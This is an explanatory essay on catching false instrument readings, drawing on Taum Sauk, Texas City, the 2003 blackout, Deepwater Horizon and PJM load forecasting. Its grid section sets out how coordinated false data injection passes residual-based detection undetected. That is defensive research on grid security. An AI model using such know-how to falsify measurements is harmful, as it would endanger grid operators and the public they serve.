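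Early the next morning the first pump stopped automatically. An operator stopped the second by hand when the reading was 1,593.7 feet, just below its automatic stopping point of 1,594. The operator and the automatic system relied on the same false reading. The true level was probably close to 1,597.7 feet, above the lowest part of the wall at 1,597.0. One pump raised the water by a foot every fifteen minutes, so the automatic stop would have come four or five minutes later.

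The backup was a pair of probes that detected contact with water. Originally either probe could stop the pumps, but staff had changed the logic so that both had to be wet for sixty seconds. This reduced needless stops but made it more likely that the system would miss an overflow. The upper probe was also higher than the tops of 33 of the wall's panels, so water could pour over the wall without touching the probe. The embankment gave way, and the reservoir emptied in about 25 minutes. According to Courthouse News, the flood injured a family of five and killed nobody.

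### Predicting a reading from other instruments

The flat reading at Taum Sauk was suspicious because the pumps were running. A physical balance makes this kind of comparison exact. Liquid that enters a vessel either leaves it or stays there, so flow meters can predict what the level sensor should read:

predicted level = starting level + (inflow − outflow) × time / cross-sectional area

A flow meter and a level sensor usually work on different principles and sit in different places, so they share fewer causes of failure than two level sensors do.

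At BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, a balance would have exposed a false reading hours before an explosion on 23 March 2005 that killed 15 people and injured 180. *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), describes the accident. Staff were restarting a distillation tower 170 feet tall, with an inside diameter of 12.5 feet. Its level transmitter covered a five-foot span within the bottom nine feet, so even a perfect instrument would have stayed at 100% once the liquid rose above that span. This one was miscalibrated, and its reading gradually fell from 97% to 78% as the tower filled.

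The night shift had left 13.3 feet of liquid in the tower. At 9:51 a.m. the day shift restarted the feed, at about 20,000 barrels a day. A barrel is 5.615 cubic feet, so the balance is:

- area of the tower: π × 6.25² = 122.7 square feet
- feed: 20,000 × 5.615 / 24 = 4,679 cubic feet an hour
- rise with no outflow: 4,679 / 122.7 = 38.1 feet an hour

Liquid did not start to leave the tower until 12:59 p.m., 3.13 hours after the restart. The balance gives a level of 13.3 + 38.1 × 3.13, or about 133 feet, at that time. The last row of the table uses the same figure for 1:04 p.m. because the outflow soon matched the feed.

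| Time | Level shown by the transmitter (feet) | Level from the balance (feet) | Level according to CSB (feet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 8.65 | 67 | 67 |
| 11:50 a.m. | 8.4 | 89 | 98 |
| 12:42 p.m. | 8.0 | 122 | 140 |
| 1:04 p.m. | 7.9 | 133 | 158 |

The CSB's levels also come from calculations made after the accident, so the match at 11:16 is not independent proof. The later gap is mostly because a furnace was heating the liquid, making it expand, while the simple balance assumes constant density. At the end, the balance is 25 feet too low, compared with 150 feet for the transmitter.

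The operator at the control board did not know about the 13.3 feet. The transmitter gave a starting level of 8.85 feet, and a faulty flow meter showed 4,100 barrels a day leaving through a valve he knew was shut. Even with those two false numbers, the balance gives a rise of 30 feet an hour. The transmitter should have reached 100% in less than a minute and stayed there.

The operator had an innocent explanation. In earlier startups the level had dropped as liquid filled the pipes and heat exchangers, and nobody had told him that the night shift had already filled them. If a cautious engineer had allowed 20 feet of level for this, about 440 barrels, the balance would have exceeded that allowance after 40 minutes, at about 10:31. That was nearly three hours before the explosion. A 1% error in the feed meter would have accounted for only 0.4 feet an hour.

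Nobody calculated the balance between the flow into the unit and the flow out. The control system showed the two flows on different screens and did not compute the balance itself. After a 1994 explosion at a Texaco plant in Milford Haven, Wales, where the displays had a similar flaw, British regulators had recommended that control systems show such balances where appropriate.

The reading would have passed the simpler checks because it was within range and changed slowly in the direction the operator expected. Duplicate instruments did not help either. A separate high-level switch had failed, and the operator took the lack of an alarm as confirmation that the level was falling. The sight glass, a window for checking the level by eye, was too dirty to read. At 1:14 p.m. liquid spilled out of the top of the tower, and six minutes later the vapour ignited.

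A balance accumulates errors, as the tank's flow model did, so it works well for detecting a large discrepancy within hours but poorly for detecting a small drift over weeks. A new measurement of the level, such as a dipstick reading, resets the accumulated error.

### Many balances at once: the power grid

A power grid has thousands of meters, and physical laws link their readings. What flows into a substation must flow out, for example. Control centres use these links to compute a state estimate, usually by weighted least squares. Let z be the list of readings, x the unknown state and R the variances of the meters' errors. In the simplified linear version, known as the DC model, a matrix H converts any state into the readings it should produce. The estimator picks the state that minimises

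J = sum over all meters of (reading − fitted value)² / variance

and the solution is x̂ = (HᵀR⁻¹H)⁻¹HᵀR⁻¹z. Meters with small variances count for more, as they do in the choice of a gain. The full AC model replaces H with nonlinear equations for voltages and phase angles, and software solves it by repeated approximation.

In a small example, one line brings 300 megawatts (MW) into a substation, and lines A and B carry away 200 MW and 100 MW. The incoming line has one meter, and each outgoing line has one at each end. Each meter has a standard error of 10 MW, although the example leaves out random noise. The two unknowns are the flows on A and B. The meter at the substation end of line A fails and reads 260 MW.

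| Meter | True flow (MW) | Readings with one fault (MW) | Residual (MW) | Normalised residual | Coordinated false readings (MW) | Residual (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming line | 300 | 300 | −15 | −2.1 | 360 | 0 |
| Line A, near end | 200 | 260 | +37.5 | +4.7 | 260 | 0 |
| Line A, far end | 200 | 200 | −22.5 | −2.8 | 260 | 0 |
| Line B, near end | 100 | 100 | +7.5 | +0.9 | 100 | 0 |
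| Line B, far end | 100 | 100 | +7.5 | +0.9 | 100 | 0 |

With the single fault, the best fit is 222.5 MW on line A and 92.5 MW on line B, and both values are wrong. *Data Injection Attacks on Smart Grids with Multiple Adversaries* (2016) points out that least squares is not robust to outliers. One bad meter therefore distorts the whole estimate and gives the sound meters residuals too, so estimators test for bad data in two stages.

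Detection means testing whether any reading is bad. If all the errors are ordinary, J follows a chi-squared distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of meters minus the number of unknowns. Here there are three degrees of freedom, so J should exceed 7.8 only one time in twenty. J is 22.5, so something is wrong.

The next step is to identify the bad reading. The raw residuals are hard to compare because each meter pulls the fit towards its own reading. The failed meter, for example, is 60 MW off but has a residual of only 37.5 MW. The test therefore divides each residual by its expected spread. *Graph Neural Networks Based Detection of Stealth False Data Injection Attacks* (2021) describes how the grid operator sets the threshold, and *A Transformer-Based Mixture-of-Experts Framework for False Data Injection Attack Detection and Localization* (2026) uses the common choice of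 three standard deviations. Only the failed meter, at 4.7, exceeds this threshold. Without that meter, the estimator recovers 200 and 100 MW exactly.

Identifying the bad meter requires spare meters. With only one meter on each of the three lines, the same fault makes all three normalised residuals 3.5 in size. The test then shows that a meter is bad but not which one, as with two level sensors in a tank.

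The test can also flag an accurate meter. Suppose that both meters on line A read 260 MW because of a shared scaling error, while the other three meters are correct. The largest normalised residual, −4.2, is now on the incoming line. The estimator discards that correct reading, and the remaining readings agree on a false flow of 260 MW. An engineer who knows that the incoming meter is more trustworthy can correct the mistake, but it can't be identified from the residuals alone. An outdated map of which lines are in service can also make accurate meters look faulty, a problem that arose in the 2003 North American blackout.

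In the table's last two columns, someone has falsified three readings together. They fit a line A flow of 260 MW perfectly, so every residual is zero. Liu, Ning and Reiter, in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, introduced this class of attack. The algebra is short. *Physically Consistent Null Space Alignment for Detection of Low-Magnitude False Data Injection* (2026) writes the residuals as Sz, where the matrix S satisfies SH = 0. An attacker who wants to shift the estimated state by c adds Hc to the readings. The new residuals are

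S(z + Hc) = Sz + SHc = Sz

which are the old ones. No threshold can catch the change, because the test measures only whether the readings are consistent with one another, and these are.

Liu and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the grid's configuration and can alter the readings of the right meters. Xiao and Weng (2026) relax the first requirement in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*. They construct such false data for the full AC model with a method that learns from data, and conclude that grids need defences beyond consistency checks.

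Attacks learned from data may fit the physics only approximately, so checks against the physics may detect them. *Cycle-Space Informed Detection of Autoencoded Blind False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) adds constraints on the flows around closed loops of lines. In simulations of four standard test grids, with 14 to 118 junctions, these constraints separated false data from normal data better than purely data-driven detection. They would not detect a perfect attack in the linear model, because readings of the form Hc also satisfy the loop constraints. An operator can detect such an attack only with a measurement that the attacker cannot alter or did not know about.

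### What it takes to overrule a reading

Disagreement from one other instrument may not be enough to show that a sensor reading is false. Suppose a level sensor is wrong 1% of the time. A pressure gauge further down the line disagrees with it 95% of the time when the sensor is wrong and 2% of the time when it is right. Before anyone looks at the gauge, the odds that the sensor is wrong are 1 to 99. A disagreement multiplies those odds by 95 / 2, or 47.5, which makes the probability that the sensor is wrong about 32%. If a second independent check of the same quality, such as a dipstick, also disagrees with the sensor, the probability rises to about 96%.

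Whether 32% is enough depends on how much harm each error would do, which depends on what the sensor shows. If it shows a safe level and the gauge suggests that the tank is nearly full, a 32% chance that the sensor is wrong is ample reason to stop the pump. If the readings are reversed, it would be reckless to keep pumping, because the sensor's alarm still has a 68% chance of being true. An operator therefore needs much less evidence to doubt a reassuring reading than to dismiss an alarming one, as long as stopping is safe and inexpensive.

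The multiplication is valid only if the second check can fail independently of the first. A forecast learned from the same sensor often isn't independent of it, whether a filter, a person or a language model uses the forecast to diagnose the fault. Suppose the tank's sensor drifts upwards by 20 centimetres an hour, and software restarts the forecast from the latest reading every hour. The residual never exceeds 20 centimetres, even though the sensor reads 4.2 metres too high after 21 hours. A balance that starts from a dipstick reading and uses a flow meter with a 1% error is off by at most 1.3 metres after the same 21 hours, so it disagrees with the sensor by at least 2.9 metres.

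A forecast from the sensor's own history catches sudden faults, because the history predates them. It is much less likely to catch an error that was already in the training data. The operators at Texas City thought it normal for the level to drop as the tower heated up. A model trained on the same transmitter's records of earlier startups would probably have predicted that drop too, so its forecast would have matched the false reading. The balance of flows into and out of the tower doesn't use the transmitter, so it would still have shown the level rising by 38 feet an hour.

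## How true readings get rejected

Software that screens out false readings can also reject true ones. The risk is greatest when the software compares each reading with the model's own forecast, because an error in the forecast then looks like an error in the sensor.

### The outlier gate

Many filters have an outlier gate, a test that a reading must pass before the filter uses it. The gate divides the residual by its expected standard error, √(P + R), and discards the reading if the result exceeds a limit, often 3. When the errors follow a bell curve and both variances are correct, a limit of 3 discards only 0.27% of sound readings. *Safety Considerations With Kalman Filters* (Cantone and Chirkis, 2019), a US Navy report for safety engineers, gives an example of a gate working well. A vehicle stands at 1.0 feet on a line, and its failing position sensor reads 10.0. The gate discards the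 reading, so the estimate is unaffected.

In the load example, the meter reads 126,000 MW and the forecast is 120,000 MW. The gate keeps or rejects the reading depending on the model's estimate of its own forecast error.

| | Stated forecast error 2,400 MW (honest) | Stated forecast error 300 MW (overconfident) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected standard error of the residual | 2,470 MW | 670 MW |
| Largest residual the gate accepts | 7,420 MW | 2,010 MW |
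| The 6,000 MW residual, in standard errors | 2.4 | 8.9 |
| Result | Reading kept | Reading discarded |
| Estimate of the load | 125,650 MW | 120,000 MW |

Without a gate, the reading moved the overconfident model's estimate only slightly, to 121,200 MW, and the gate removes even that correction. Since the model's real errors are still about 2,400 MW, the narrow gate discards about 42% of sound readings instead of 0.27%. The discarded readings would have revealed the largest forecast errors, so the gate removes the best evidence that the model is wrong.

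If the meter had the scaling fault described earlier, the narrow gate would have correctly discarded the 126,000 MW reading, and the well-calibrated model's wider gate would have let the false reading through. A gate measures how unlikely a reading is under the forecast, which is useful evidence of a fault only if the confidence placed in the forecast is justified.

A tight gate can do harm even when the model is correct. In another of Cantone and Chirkis's examples, a vehicle stands still at 1.0 feet and ten noisy readings average 0.96. With the limit at one standard error, the filter keeps only four of them, 0.60, 0.20, 0.60 and 0.40, which average 0.45. The first two readings happened to be low, so the gate accepted later readings that agreed with them and discarded others, including one of exactly 1.00. The report suggests a limit of five or more standard errors for catching instrument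 failures, but the overconfident load model would still discard a true reading at 8.9.

Some filters also tighten the gate when they tune themselves. They adjust the sensor variance R until the average squared residual matches the value predicted without gating. Because gating lowers the measured average, the tuning makes R too small. In a simulated tracking problem in *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters*, this tuning reduced the noise scale to about 0.80 of its true value. The filter then accepted 91.0% of readings, compared with 93.6% when R was fixed at the correct value. Tuning towards the average expected after gating brought the scale to 1.04 and the acceptance rate to 93.9%.

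### Drift after repeated rejection

When the gate discards a reading, the filter keeps its prediction and starts the next one from there. If the model is wrong, the next residual is usually larger, so the gate discards the next reading too.

The tank's filter has a gain of 0.2, and with a limit of 3 its gate accepts residuals up to 33.5 centimetres. The level is 5.0 metres and the pump is at half speed when a valve downstream jams shut. The level rises by 10 centimetres a minute, but the model still includes the draw and predicts no change. Without sensor noise, the residuals in the first four minutes are 10, 18, 24 and 30 centimetres. The filter accepts these readings but closes only a fifth of the gap each time. In the fifth minute the residual reaches 33.6 centimetres, and the gate discards the reading.

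From then on the estimate stays at 5.16 metres while the tank fills. The gate discards every reading, all of them correct, until the tank overflows 45 minutes later. By then the filter's reported standard error is 16 centimetres, but its actual error is 4.84 metres. Without the gate, the estimate would have lagged about 40 centimetres behind the true level, and the controller would have had plenty of time to stop the pump.

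Cantone and Chirkis describe the same failure in satellite tracking. Uneven heating makes the atmosphere swell, which increases the drag on a satellite. If the model omits this drag, its predictions diverge from the real orbit until the filter rejects the measurements and continues without their corrections. The output can look smooth throughout, so a smooth estimate doesn't show that the filter is working.

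### Reopening the gate

A filter's stated variance grows while it goes without readings, and this widens the gate. A reply in *EKF2 Innovation Rejection*, a discussion on the forum for the drone autopilot PX4, gives this as the reason the filter eventually accepts valid satellite positions again. Whether this happens depends on how fast the variance grows. In the tank, the gate widens by only about half a centimetre a minute while the residual grows by ten centimetres, so the filter never accepts correct readings again. Even if the estimate's error stayed at one metre, the gate would take more than three hours to widen enough to accept a correct reading.

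Engineers can speed this up by doubling the variance after each rejection. The tank's filter would then accept a reading five minutes after the first rejection, with a gain of about 0.9, which would move the estimate most of the way to the true level. But the rule would also accept false readings from a faulty sensor. If the level were 5.0 metres and the sensor were stuck at 9.2, the gate would accept the false reading ten minutes after first rejecting it, with a gain close to 1.

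A reset is more abrupt, because the filter drops its estimate and adopts the reading. PX4's documentation describes two policies for satellite positions. The default assumes that the satellite signal is generally reliable, so the filter resets to it after a long enough run of rejections, provided no other source of position is in use. Dead-reckoning mode assumes that the signal may be permanently lost, so it avoids resets while the drone has other ways to estimate its position or velocity.

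PX4's documentation also covers turning satellite navigation on in mid-flight. The default setting recovers if the data are valid and the drone's own estimate has drifted too far, but faulty data will reset the drone to a false position, which the documentation describes as potentially dangerous. Dead-reckoning mode rejects faulty data, but it also labels valid data faulty when the drone's own estimate has drifted too far. The better setting depends on whether the satellite data or the drone's estimate is more likely to be wrong on that flight.

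If the variances are correct and the errors are independent, the chance of rejecting three sound readings in a row is about one in 50 million. Chance is therefore not a reasonable explanation for three straight rejections, and either the sensor or the model is faulty. The controller can then raise an alarm, look for independent evidence and move the process to a safer state, instead of silently continuing on the forecast. In the tank, the alarm would come in the seventh minute, about 43 minutes before the overflow.

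### Filled gaps and frozen values

A true reading can also be rejected because it conflicts with a forecast that has been mistaken for a measurement. When a sensor stops reporting, software often fills the gap so that later calculations can run. If the software uses the model's forecast and stores it in the same column as the readings, nobody can later tell which values were measured.

When software fills missing readings with the forecast, the filled values hide the forecast's errors. Suppose a grid model's forecast is 1,500 MW too low all day and the meter is out of service for 12 of the 24 hours. The filled hours have residuals of zero, so the average residual is 750 MW, and a bias correction based on that average removes half the error. A model retrained on those records would learn partly from its own output. Voting between sensors fails in a similar way. If two of a tank's three level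 sensors stop working and software fills both gaps with a forecast of 5.0 metres, the median is 5.0 metres, and the vote rejects the working sensor's reading of 9.2 metres.

People also fill gaps in sensor data. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) explains that when telemetry fails, grid staff have to enter some essential values by hand. They may copy a neighbouring company's reading or work out a plausible value. This is reasonable as long as the value is labelled with its source and the software leaves it out of any test of the model.

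A stale value is a real measurement that is no longer current. In the tank, where model errors add 5 square centimetres of variance a minute, the filter should give an hour-old reading a standard error of 20 centimetres instead of 10. If software repeats the reading every minute without its original timestamp, the filter treats one old measurement as sixty new ones. A stale screen misleads people in the same way, especially an alarm list, because an empty list normally means that nothing is wrong.

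### The blackout of 14 August 2003

The blackout affected an area with about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. It began in northern Ohio, on the utility FirstEnergy's network. Midwest ISO (MISO), a regional coordinator, was responsible for spotting problems on that network and neighbouring ones. Both organisations' control centres received correct data all afternoon.

At about 12:15, MISO's state estimator, the software that fits a model of the grid to the meter readings, produced a result with an unacceptably large mismatch because the model still included a line that was out of service. To work on the problem, an analyst turned off the trigger that ran the estimator every five minutes. The analyst corrected the model by 13:00, but forgot to turn the trigger back on and went to lunch.

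Staff noticed at about 14:40 and restored the trigger, but the estimator failed again because another line, Stuart-Atlanta, had tripped at 14:02 and the model still listed it as in service. At 15:09 an engineer suggested that this line was the problem, and an operator replied, wrongly, that it was working. For the next twenty minutes the engineer tried to fit correct flow measurements to an incorrect model of the grid. A call to the neighbouring coordinator, PJM, then confirmed that the line was out. The estimator was back in full automatic operation at 16:04.

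At FirstEnergy, the alarm software stalled after the last valid alarm arrived at 14:14. The server that ran it failed at 14:41 and the backup at 14:54. Some screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds took up to 59 seconds. The pens on the paper strip charts kept drawing the last valid value as a flat line. Support staff restarted the main server at 15:08 and thought they had fixed the problem, but the alarms still didn't work. The staff hadn't told the control room about the failure. The rest of the system went on collecting valid measurements, which operators could have looked up if they had known to.

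Three major lines then touched overgrown trees and tripped, at 15:05, 15:32 and 15:41. None exceeded its emergency rating, and the first was carrying only 44% of it. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines.

People outside the control room noticed the trouble and reported it. At 14:32 the neighbouring utility AEP called about a line the two companies shared, which had tripped and reconnected five minutes earlier. FirstEnergy had no alarm for it and did not follow up. AEP called again at 15:19 with confirmation from its equipment at the site, and the operator replied that without an alarm there was no sign of trouble. A minute later AEP's staff decided to treat their equipment's record as a "fluke". The Perry nuclear plant reported voltage spikes, and MISO called about an overload. It was 15:42 before a FirstEnergy operator told the support staff that nothing seemed to be updating.

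Dismissing one odd call may have been reasonable. If the chance that the alarm system has silently failed is one in a thousand, and an outside report of a trip without a matching alarm is twenty times as likely when it has failed, one such report raises the probability of failure to 2%. Two independent reports raise it to 29%, and three to 89%, but someone has to combine them. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force concluded that the most critical factor in the delay was that FirstEnergy's operators rarely shared such clues. They kept separate handwritten logs, and one of them worked across the hall from the others.

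The missing alarms were also a clue. NERC, the industry's reliability council, noted in its own 2004 final report that operators would normally have expected scores of routine alarms in the ninety minutes that passed before they grew suspicious. If forty alarms arrive at random over ninety minutes, the chance that none arrive in a given fifteen minutes is about one in 800. A monitor that checked for regular messages from the alarm software could have caught the failure early, but FirstEnergy had no such monitor.

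The failures contributed in different ways:

| Failure | When | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| MISO's state estimator | 12:15 to 16:04 | No regional warning after 15:05 that one more loss could overload other lines |
| MISO's monitoring tool for key lines, which used an outdated list of outages | From 15:05 | Missed an overload risk that it could have shown by 15:10 |
| FirstEnergy's alarms | From 14:14 | Operators did not learn of line trips as they happened |
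| Discounted outside reports | 14:32 to about 15:45 | Operators did not discover that their alarms had failed |
| Overgrown trees | From 15:05 | Tripped the three major lines |

The Stuart-Atlanta line had no significant effect on power flows in FirstEnergy's area, and its loss mattered only because it stopped the estimator from working. The trees, in contrast, physically reduced the network's capacity. Working displays would have shown this reduction but could not have reversed it.

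NERC judged each of the causes it listed to be necessary for the blackout, including the undetected alarm failure, MISO's outdated information and the trees. It classed poor communication inside the control room as only a contributing factor. The judgement is best supported for the trees, because better information would have helped only if operators had acted on it. The Task Force's simulations indicate that cutting 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 16:05:57, when a fourth major line tripped, could have averted the wider blackout. A warning at 15:10 would have left operators 55 minutes to do this. However, FirstEnergy could disconnect few customers remotely, and its operators had no simulator training for such an emergency.

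### The pressure test on Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, the crew of the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon was preparing to leave BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. They first had to check that the cement at the bottom was keeping oil and gas out, which they did with a negative-pressure test. In this test, the crew lowers the pressure inside the well below that of the surrounding rock, closes the well and waits. If the seal is good, the pressure stays at zero.

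On the first attempt, the crew could not get the pressure in the drill pipe below 260 pounds per square inch (psi), and it rose to 1,262 psi after they closed the pipe. This had a harmless explanation, because fluid was leaking down past a rubber seal around the pipe and the crew could see the level above the seal falling. They tightened the seal, which stopped the leak, so the leak could not explain the results of the next two attempts. On the second, the pressure fell to zero but rose to 773 psi after they closed the pipe. On the third, it rose to 1,400 psi.

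BP's witnesses said that drilling crew members employed by Transocean, the rig's owner, attributed the pressure to a "bladder effect". On this theory, heavy fluid above the rubber seal pressed on it and passed pressure into the well below. Transocean disputes those accounts, and several people in the discussion died that night, so the details of what was said are uncertain. The theory was wrong. Even if the effect had existed, releasing the pressure would have removed it.

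The supervisors then repeated the test on the kill line, a separate pipe into the same space. It showed zero pressure and no flow for thirty minutes, and they accepted this as a pass although the drill pipe still read 1,400 psi. The readings did not support that conclusion, because if the kill line was open, both pipes should have shown the same pressure, whatever its source, and if it was blocked, its zero reading was not evidence about the cement. The crew already had reason to doubt the line, because when they opened it to the well shortly before 5 p.m., after setting both pipes to about 1,250 psi, the drill pipe jumped to 1,400 and the kill line dropped to 645.

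Calculating the expected results beforehand would have made the high reading harder to dismiss. About 15 barrels of fluid came out during the second attempt, when the crew should have expected three to five. A well with no cement would have produced a reading of roughly 1,400 psi, so the failed seal explained both why there was pressure and why it was so high. Nobody had worked out the expected volumes, and the written procedure had no pass-fail criterion.

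The crew went on to replace the heavy fluid that was holding back the oil and gas, and the well blew out that evening. WorkBoat's *Deepwater Horizon blowout preventer failed due to unrecognized pipe buckling* reports 11 deaths, 17 serious injuries and a spill that lasted 87 days. Repeating the test properly would have taken some hours. If a blowout is ten thousand times as bad as that delay, a 0.01% chance that the reading was true would have been enough to justify repeating the test.

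### What carries over to AI operators

Neither accident involved a learned model, but an AI operator can reject true readings in the same ways. A gate uses a residual and two variances, so a learned forecast with an overconfident error estimate will make it reject true readings, just as a hand-built forecast would. A learned controller also receives frozen or filled data as ordinary numbers unless an engineer supplies their age and origin. FirstEnergy's operators could still get information by telephone, but a controller whose only inputs come from one data system has no independent source when that system fails.

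An AI operator can make a mistake similar to the drilling crew's. A language model can write a plausible explanation for almost any reading, and fluency doesn't make the explanation more reliable. Checking a prediction that had to hold if the bladder theory was true, such as equal pressure in both pipes, would have exposed the theory as wrong. Software can require an AI operator to record the expected reading and the pass criterion before a test, and can block the next step if the result falls outside the range. This protects against explanations invented after the test, but the prediction itself can still be wrong.

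Other causes were specific to people and their workplaces. An AI operator doesn't take breaks and can read every log and call transcript at once, so it could have combined reports that FirstEnergy's operators did not. But AEP, MISO and the nuclear plant noticed different problems partly because they had separate staff and tools. If they all relied on copies of one AI operator, the copies might make the same mistake, and several reports that seemed independent would then provide little more evidence than one.

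Neither accident shows how often an AI operator would reject a true reading, or even how often people do. Investigators study cases in which dismissing a strange report led to disaster, but seldom the many in which the report was a false alarm. A controller that stopped for every false alarm would cause problems of its own.

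## Load forecasts and live dispatch on the power grid

A power grid's wires store almost no electricity, so power plants have to produce what customers use at every moment. Because many plants are slow to start, grid operators rely on a load forecast and correct it as readings arrive. Many operators aim for an error of about 3% or less, according to *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023), by the US energy regulator FERC and the reliability council NERC. PJM, which runs the grid and the wholesale power market in all or part of 13 eastern US states and Washington, D.C., missed that target badly in two winter storms, forecasting too little load in December 2022 and too much in January 2026.

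### From the day before to the last few seconds

Grid operators first decide which plants to start (commitment), then set how much each running plant produces (dispatch). PJM's report on the 2022 storm describes the first steps in this table, and the last two are common to most large grids.

| Step | When | What it relies on | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day-ahead market | Closes at 11 a.m. the day before | Buyers' bids | Which plants have a commitment to run |
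| Reliability commitment | After 4:15 p.m. the day before | PJM's load forecast, plus reserves | Which extra plants start |
| Intraday revision | Throughout the day | New forecasts and reports from plants | Which fast-starting gas turbines run |
| Real-time dispatch | Every five minutes | A forecast for the next few minutes and the latest readings | Output of running plants |
| Automatic generation control | Every few seconds | Frequency and the flows to neighbouring grids | Output of plants that follow its signal |

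Suppose the day-ahead forecast for 8 a.m. is 120,000 MW and the load turns out to be 126,000. By midnight the load is running well above the forecast, so staff raise the 8 a.m. figure to 124,500 and schedule gas turbines for the extra 4,500. Just before eight, the five-minute dispatch uses a forecast of 125,800 and raises the output of running plants by another 1,300. Automatic generation control, which doesn't use a forecast, raises output by the last 200 MW.

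Each step has a smaller error to correct and less time to do so. It also depends on earlier steps, because five-minute dispatch can't raise the output of a plant that nobody has started.

### Frequency and area control error

Automatic generation control can work without a forecast because an imbalance changes the grid's frequency. Most generators are heavy machines that spin in step with the grid, at a rate that gives 60 hertz in North America. If customers draw more power than the turbines supply, the difference comes out of the generators' kinetic energy, and they slow down. At first, the frequency changes at this rate:

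change per second = 60 × (turbine power − load) / (2 × kinetic energy)

On a very large grid with 2 million megawatt-seconds of kinetic energy, a shortage of 2,000 MW lowers the frequency by 0.03 hertz in the first second. The generators' governors then respond and slow the fall. For the same shortage, the generators slow down at the same rate whether the load forecast was 120,000 MW or 130,000 MW.

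Frequency is also easy to verify, because it is nearly the same at every socket on the grid and a faulty meter's readings soon differ from all the others. But it shows only the current imbalance between supply and demand, not whether load has risen or a plant has failed, or how much power the grid will need in an hour. Frequency can also be normal while voltages are dangerous, as they were before the 2025 Iberian blackout.

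Frequency doesn't show whose plants should respond, either. PJM shares one frequency with most of eastern North America, where many organisations each balance their own area. Each of them calculates its area control error (ACE), which in simplified form is

ACE = (actual exports − scheduled exports) + β × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

Here β is the extra power, in megawatts, that the area should supply for each hertz the frequency falls. Suppose β is 12,000 and an area has agreed to export 5,000 MW but is exporting only 4,200 MW. If the frequency is 59.98 hertz, its ACE is −800 + 12,000 × (−0.02), or −1,040 MW. The area is 1,040 MW short, so automatic generation control raises its plants' output until the ACE is close to zero.

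Now suppose the area is in balance and a neighbour loses a power plant. The frequency falls to 59.98 Hz, and the area's governors add 240 MW, which flows out as extra exports. The two terms are +240 and −240, so the ACE is zero. The governors keep supplying the extra power, and the neighbour has to replace the output it lost.

ACE depends on the meters that measure exports, not on a load forecast. Neighbouring areas normally share the meter on each connecting line. If that meter reads the flow 500 MW too low, the exporting area produces 500 MW too much and the importing area 500 MW too little. Total production is still right and the frequency stays normal, so only another flow measurement can reveal the fault.

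Small errors in ACE are routine. Smith and Kimmel (2026) explain in *System Operations Report*, a regular PJM review, that ACE may not stay beyond a set limit for more than 30 minutes at a time. PJM itself aims to keep ACE within the limit for 99% of the minutes in each month.

### What an average error hides

In January 2026 the error in PJM's load forecast averaged 1.73% across all hours and 1.87% at the daily peak, according to Smith and Kimmel. At a load of 120,000 MW, 1.73% is about 2,100 MW, which the later steps can normally absorb. But the peak error was over 3% on four days. The forecast was 3.56% too low on the 12th, and too high by 4.07% on the 20th, 7.65% on the 27th and 5.41% on the 28th. If the 1.87% is a plain average of the 31 daily errors, those four days account for over a third of the total, and the other 27 average about 1.4%.

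PJM's overall record for December 2022 also looked good. FERC and NERC found that its forecast error at the daily peak exceeded 3% on only one day between the 1st and the 23rd. According to PJM's *System Operations Report* (2023), the company met its 99% balancing goal in every month of 2022. One percent of December is about seven and a half hours, so a grid can meet that goal and still be out of balance for a whole night.

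Alison Silverstein, a consultant who used to work for the federal regulator, told S&P Global (2023) that what matters is "not the mean but the misses". An average of absolute errors also treats a forecast that is 5% too high the same as one that is 5% too low. Extreme weather raises demand and shuts down power plants, so large errors tend to come when there is little spare capacity. A more useful score would count errors separately by direction and by how much spare capacity there was.

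### December 2022: a forecast that was too low

Winter Storm Elliott reached PJM on Friday 23 December 2022, at the start of a holiday weekend. The temperature in some areas fell by 29°F in 12 hours, compared with a previous record of 22°F. According to PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Overview* (2023), PJM forecast a load of 126,968 MW for the day and called on more than 155,750 MW of capacity, which seemed a generous margin. The load that evening was about 136,000 MW.

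*Winter Storm Elliot PJM Performance* (Sotkiewicz, 2023), a set of slides criticising PJM's handling of the storm, shows how the load forecast for 8 a.m. the next morning changed. The load at that hour was 131,041 MW, including an estimate of the extra power customers would have used if PJM had not paid them to cut back.

| When PJM made the forecast | Forecast for 8 a.m. on the 24th (MW) | Error |
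|---|---|---|
| 23 December, 5:45 a.m. | 119,745 | −8.6% |
| 23 December, 5:45 p.m. | 120,177 | −8.3% |
| 23 December, 11:45 p.m. | 126,155 | −3.7% |
| 24 December, 5:45 a.m. | 129,244 | −1.4% |

The forecast for the next morning's peak rose by only about 400 MW during the day on the 23rd, and at 5:45 p.m. it was still about 10,900 MW too low. Over the next six hours it closed more than half of that gap. A bias correction could have done better. The load at 6 p.m. on the 23rd was 10,700 MW above that morning's forecast for the hour. Adding this error to the 5:45 p.m. forecast for the next morning gives 130,900 MW, which is almost exactly right. A match that close is partly luck, but even a rougher correction would have given PJM a much better figure about 13 hours before the peak.

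PJM told S&P Global that its model had no past example of such a sharp fall in temperature together with a holiday and a weekend. Sotkiewicz argues that PJM should have looked at the weather and ignored the calendar, since similar cold in January 2014 had brought a load of more than 136,000 MW. Both explanations can be true, because a model trained on years of mild Christmases can underestimate demand during a cold one even when its records include comparable cold days. Sotkiewicz picked his comparison after the event, but PJM could have made it beforehand.

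An earlier correction would still have come too late for some gas plants. Traders bought gas for 24 to 27 December on the morning of the 23rd, when PJM's forecast for the next morning was still below 120,000 MW. The main chance to buy that gas had passed by the evening, when readings showed how high demand was. PJM reported that many gas plants without a day-ahead commitment later failed for lack of fuel.

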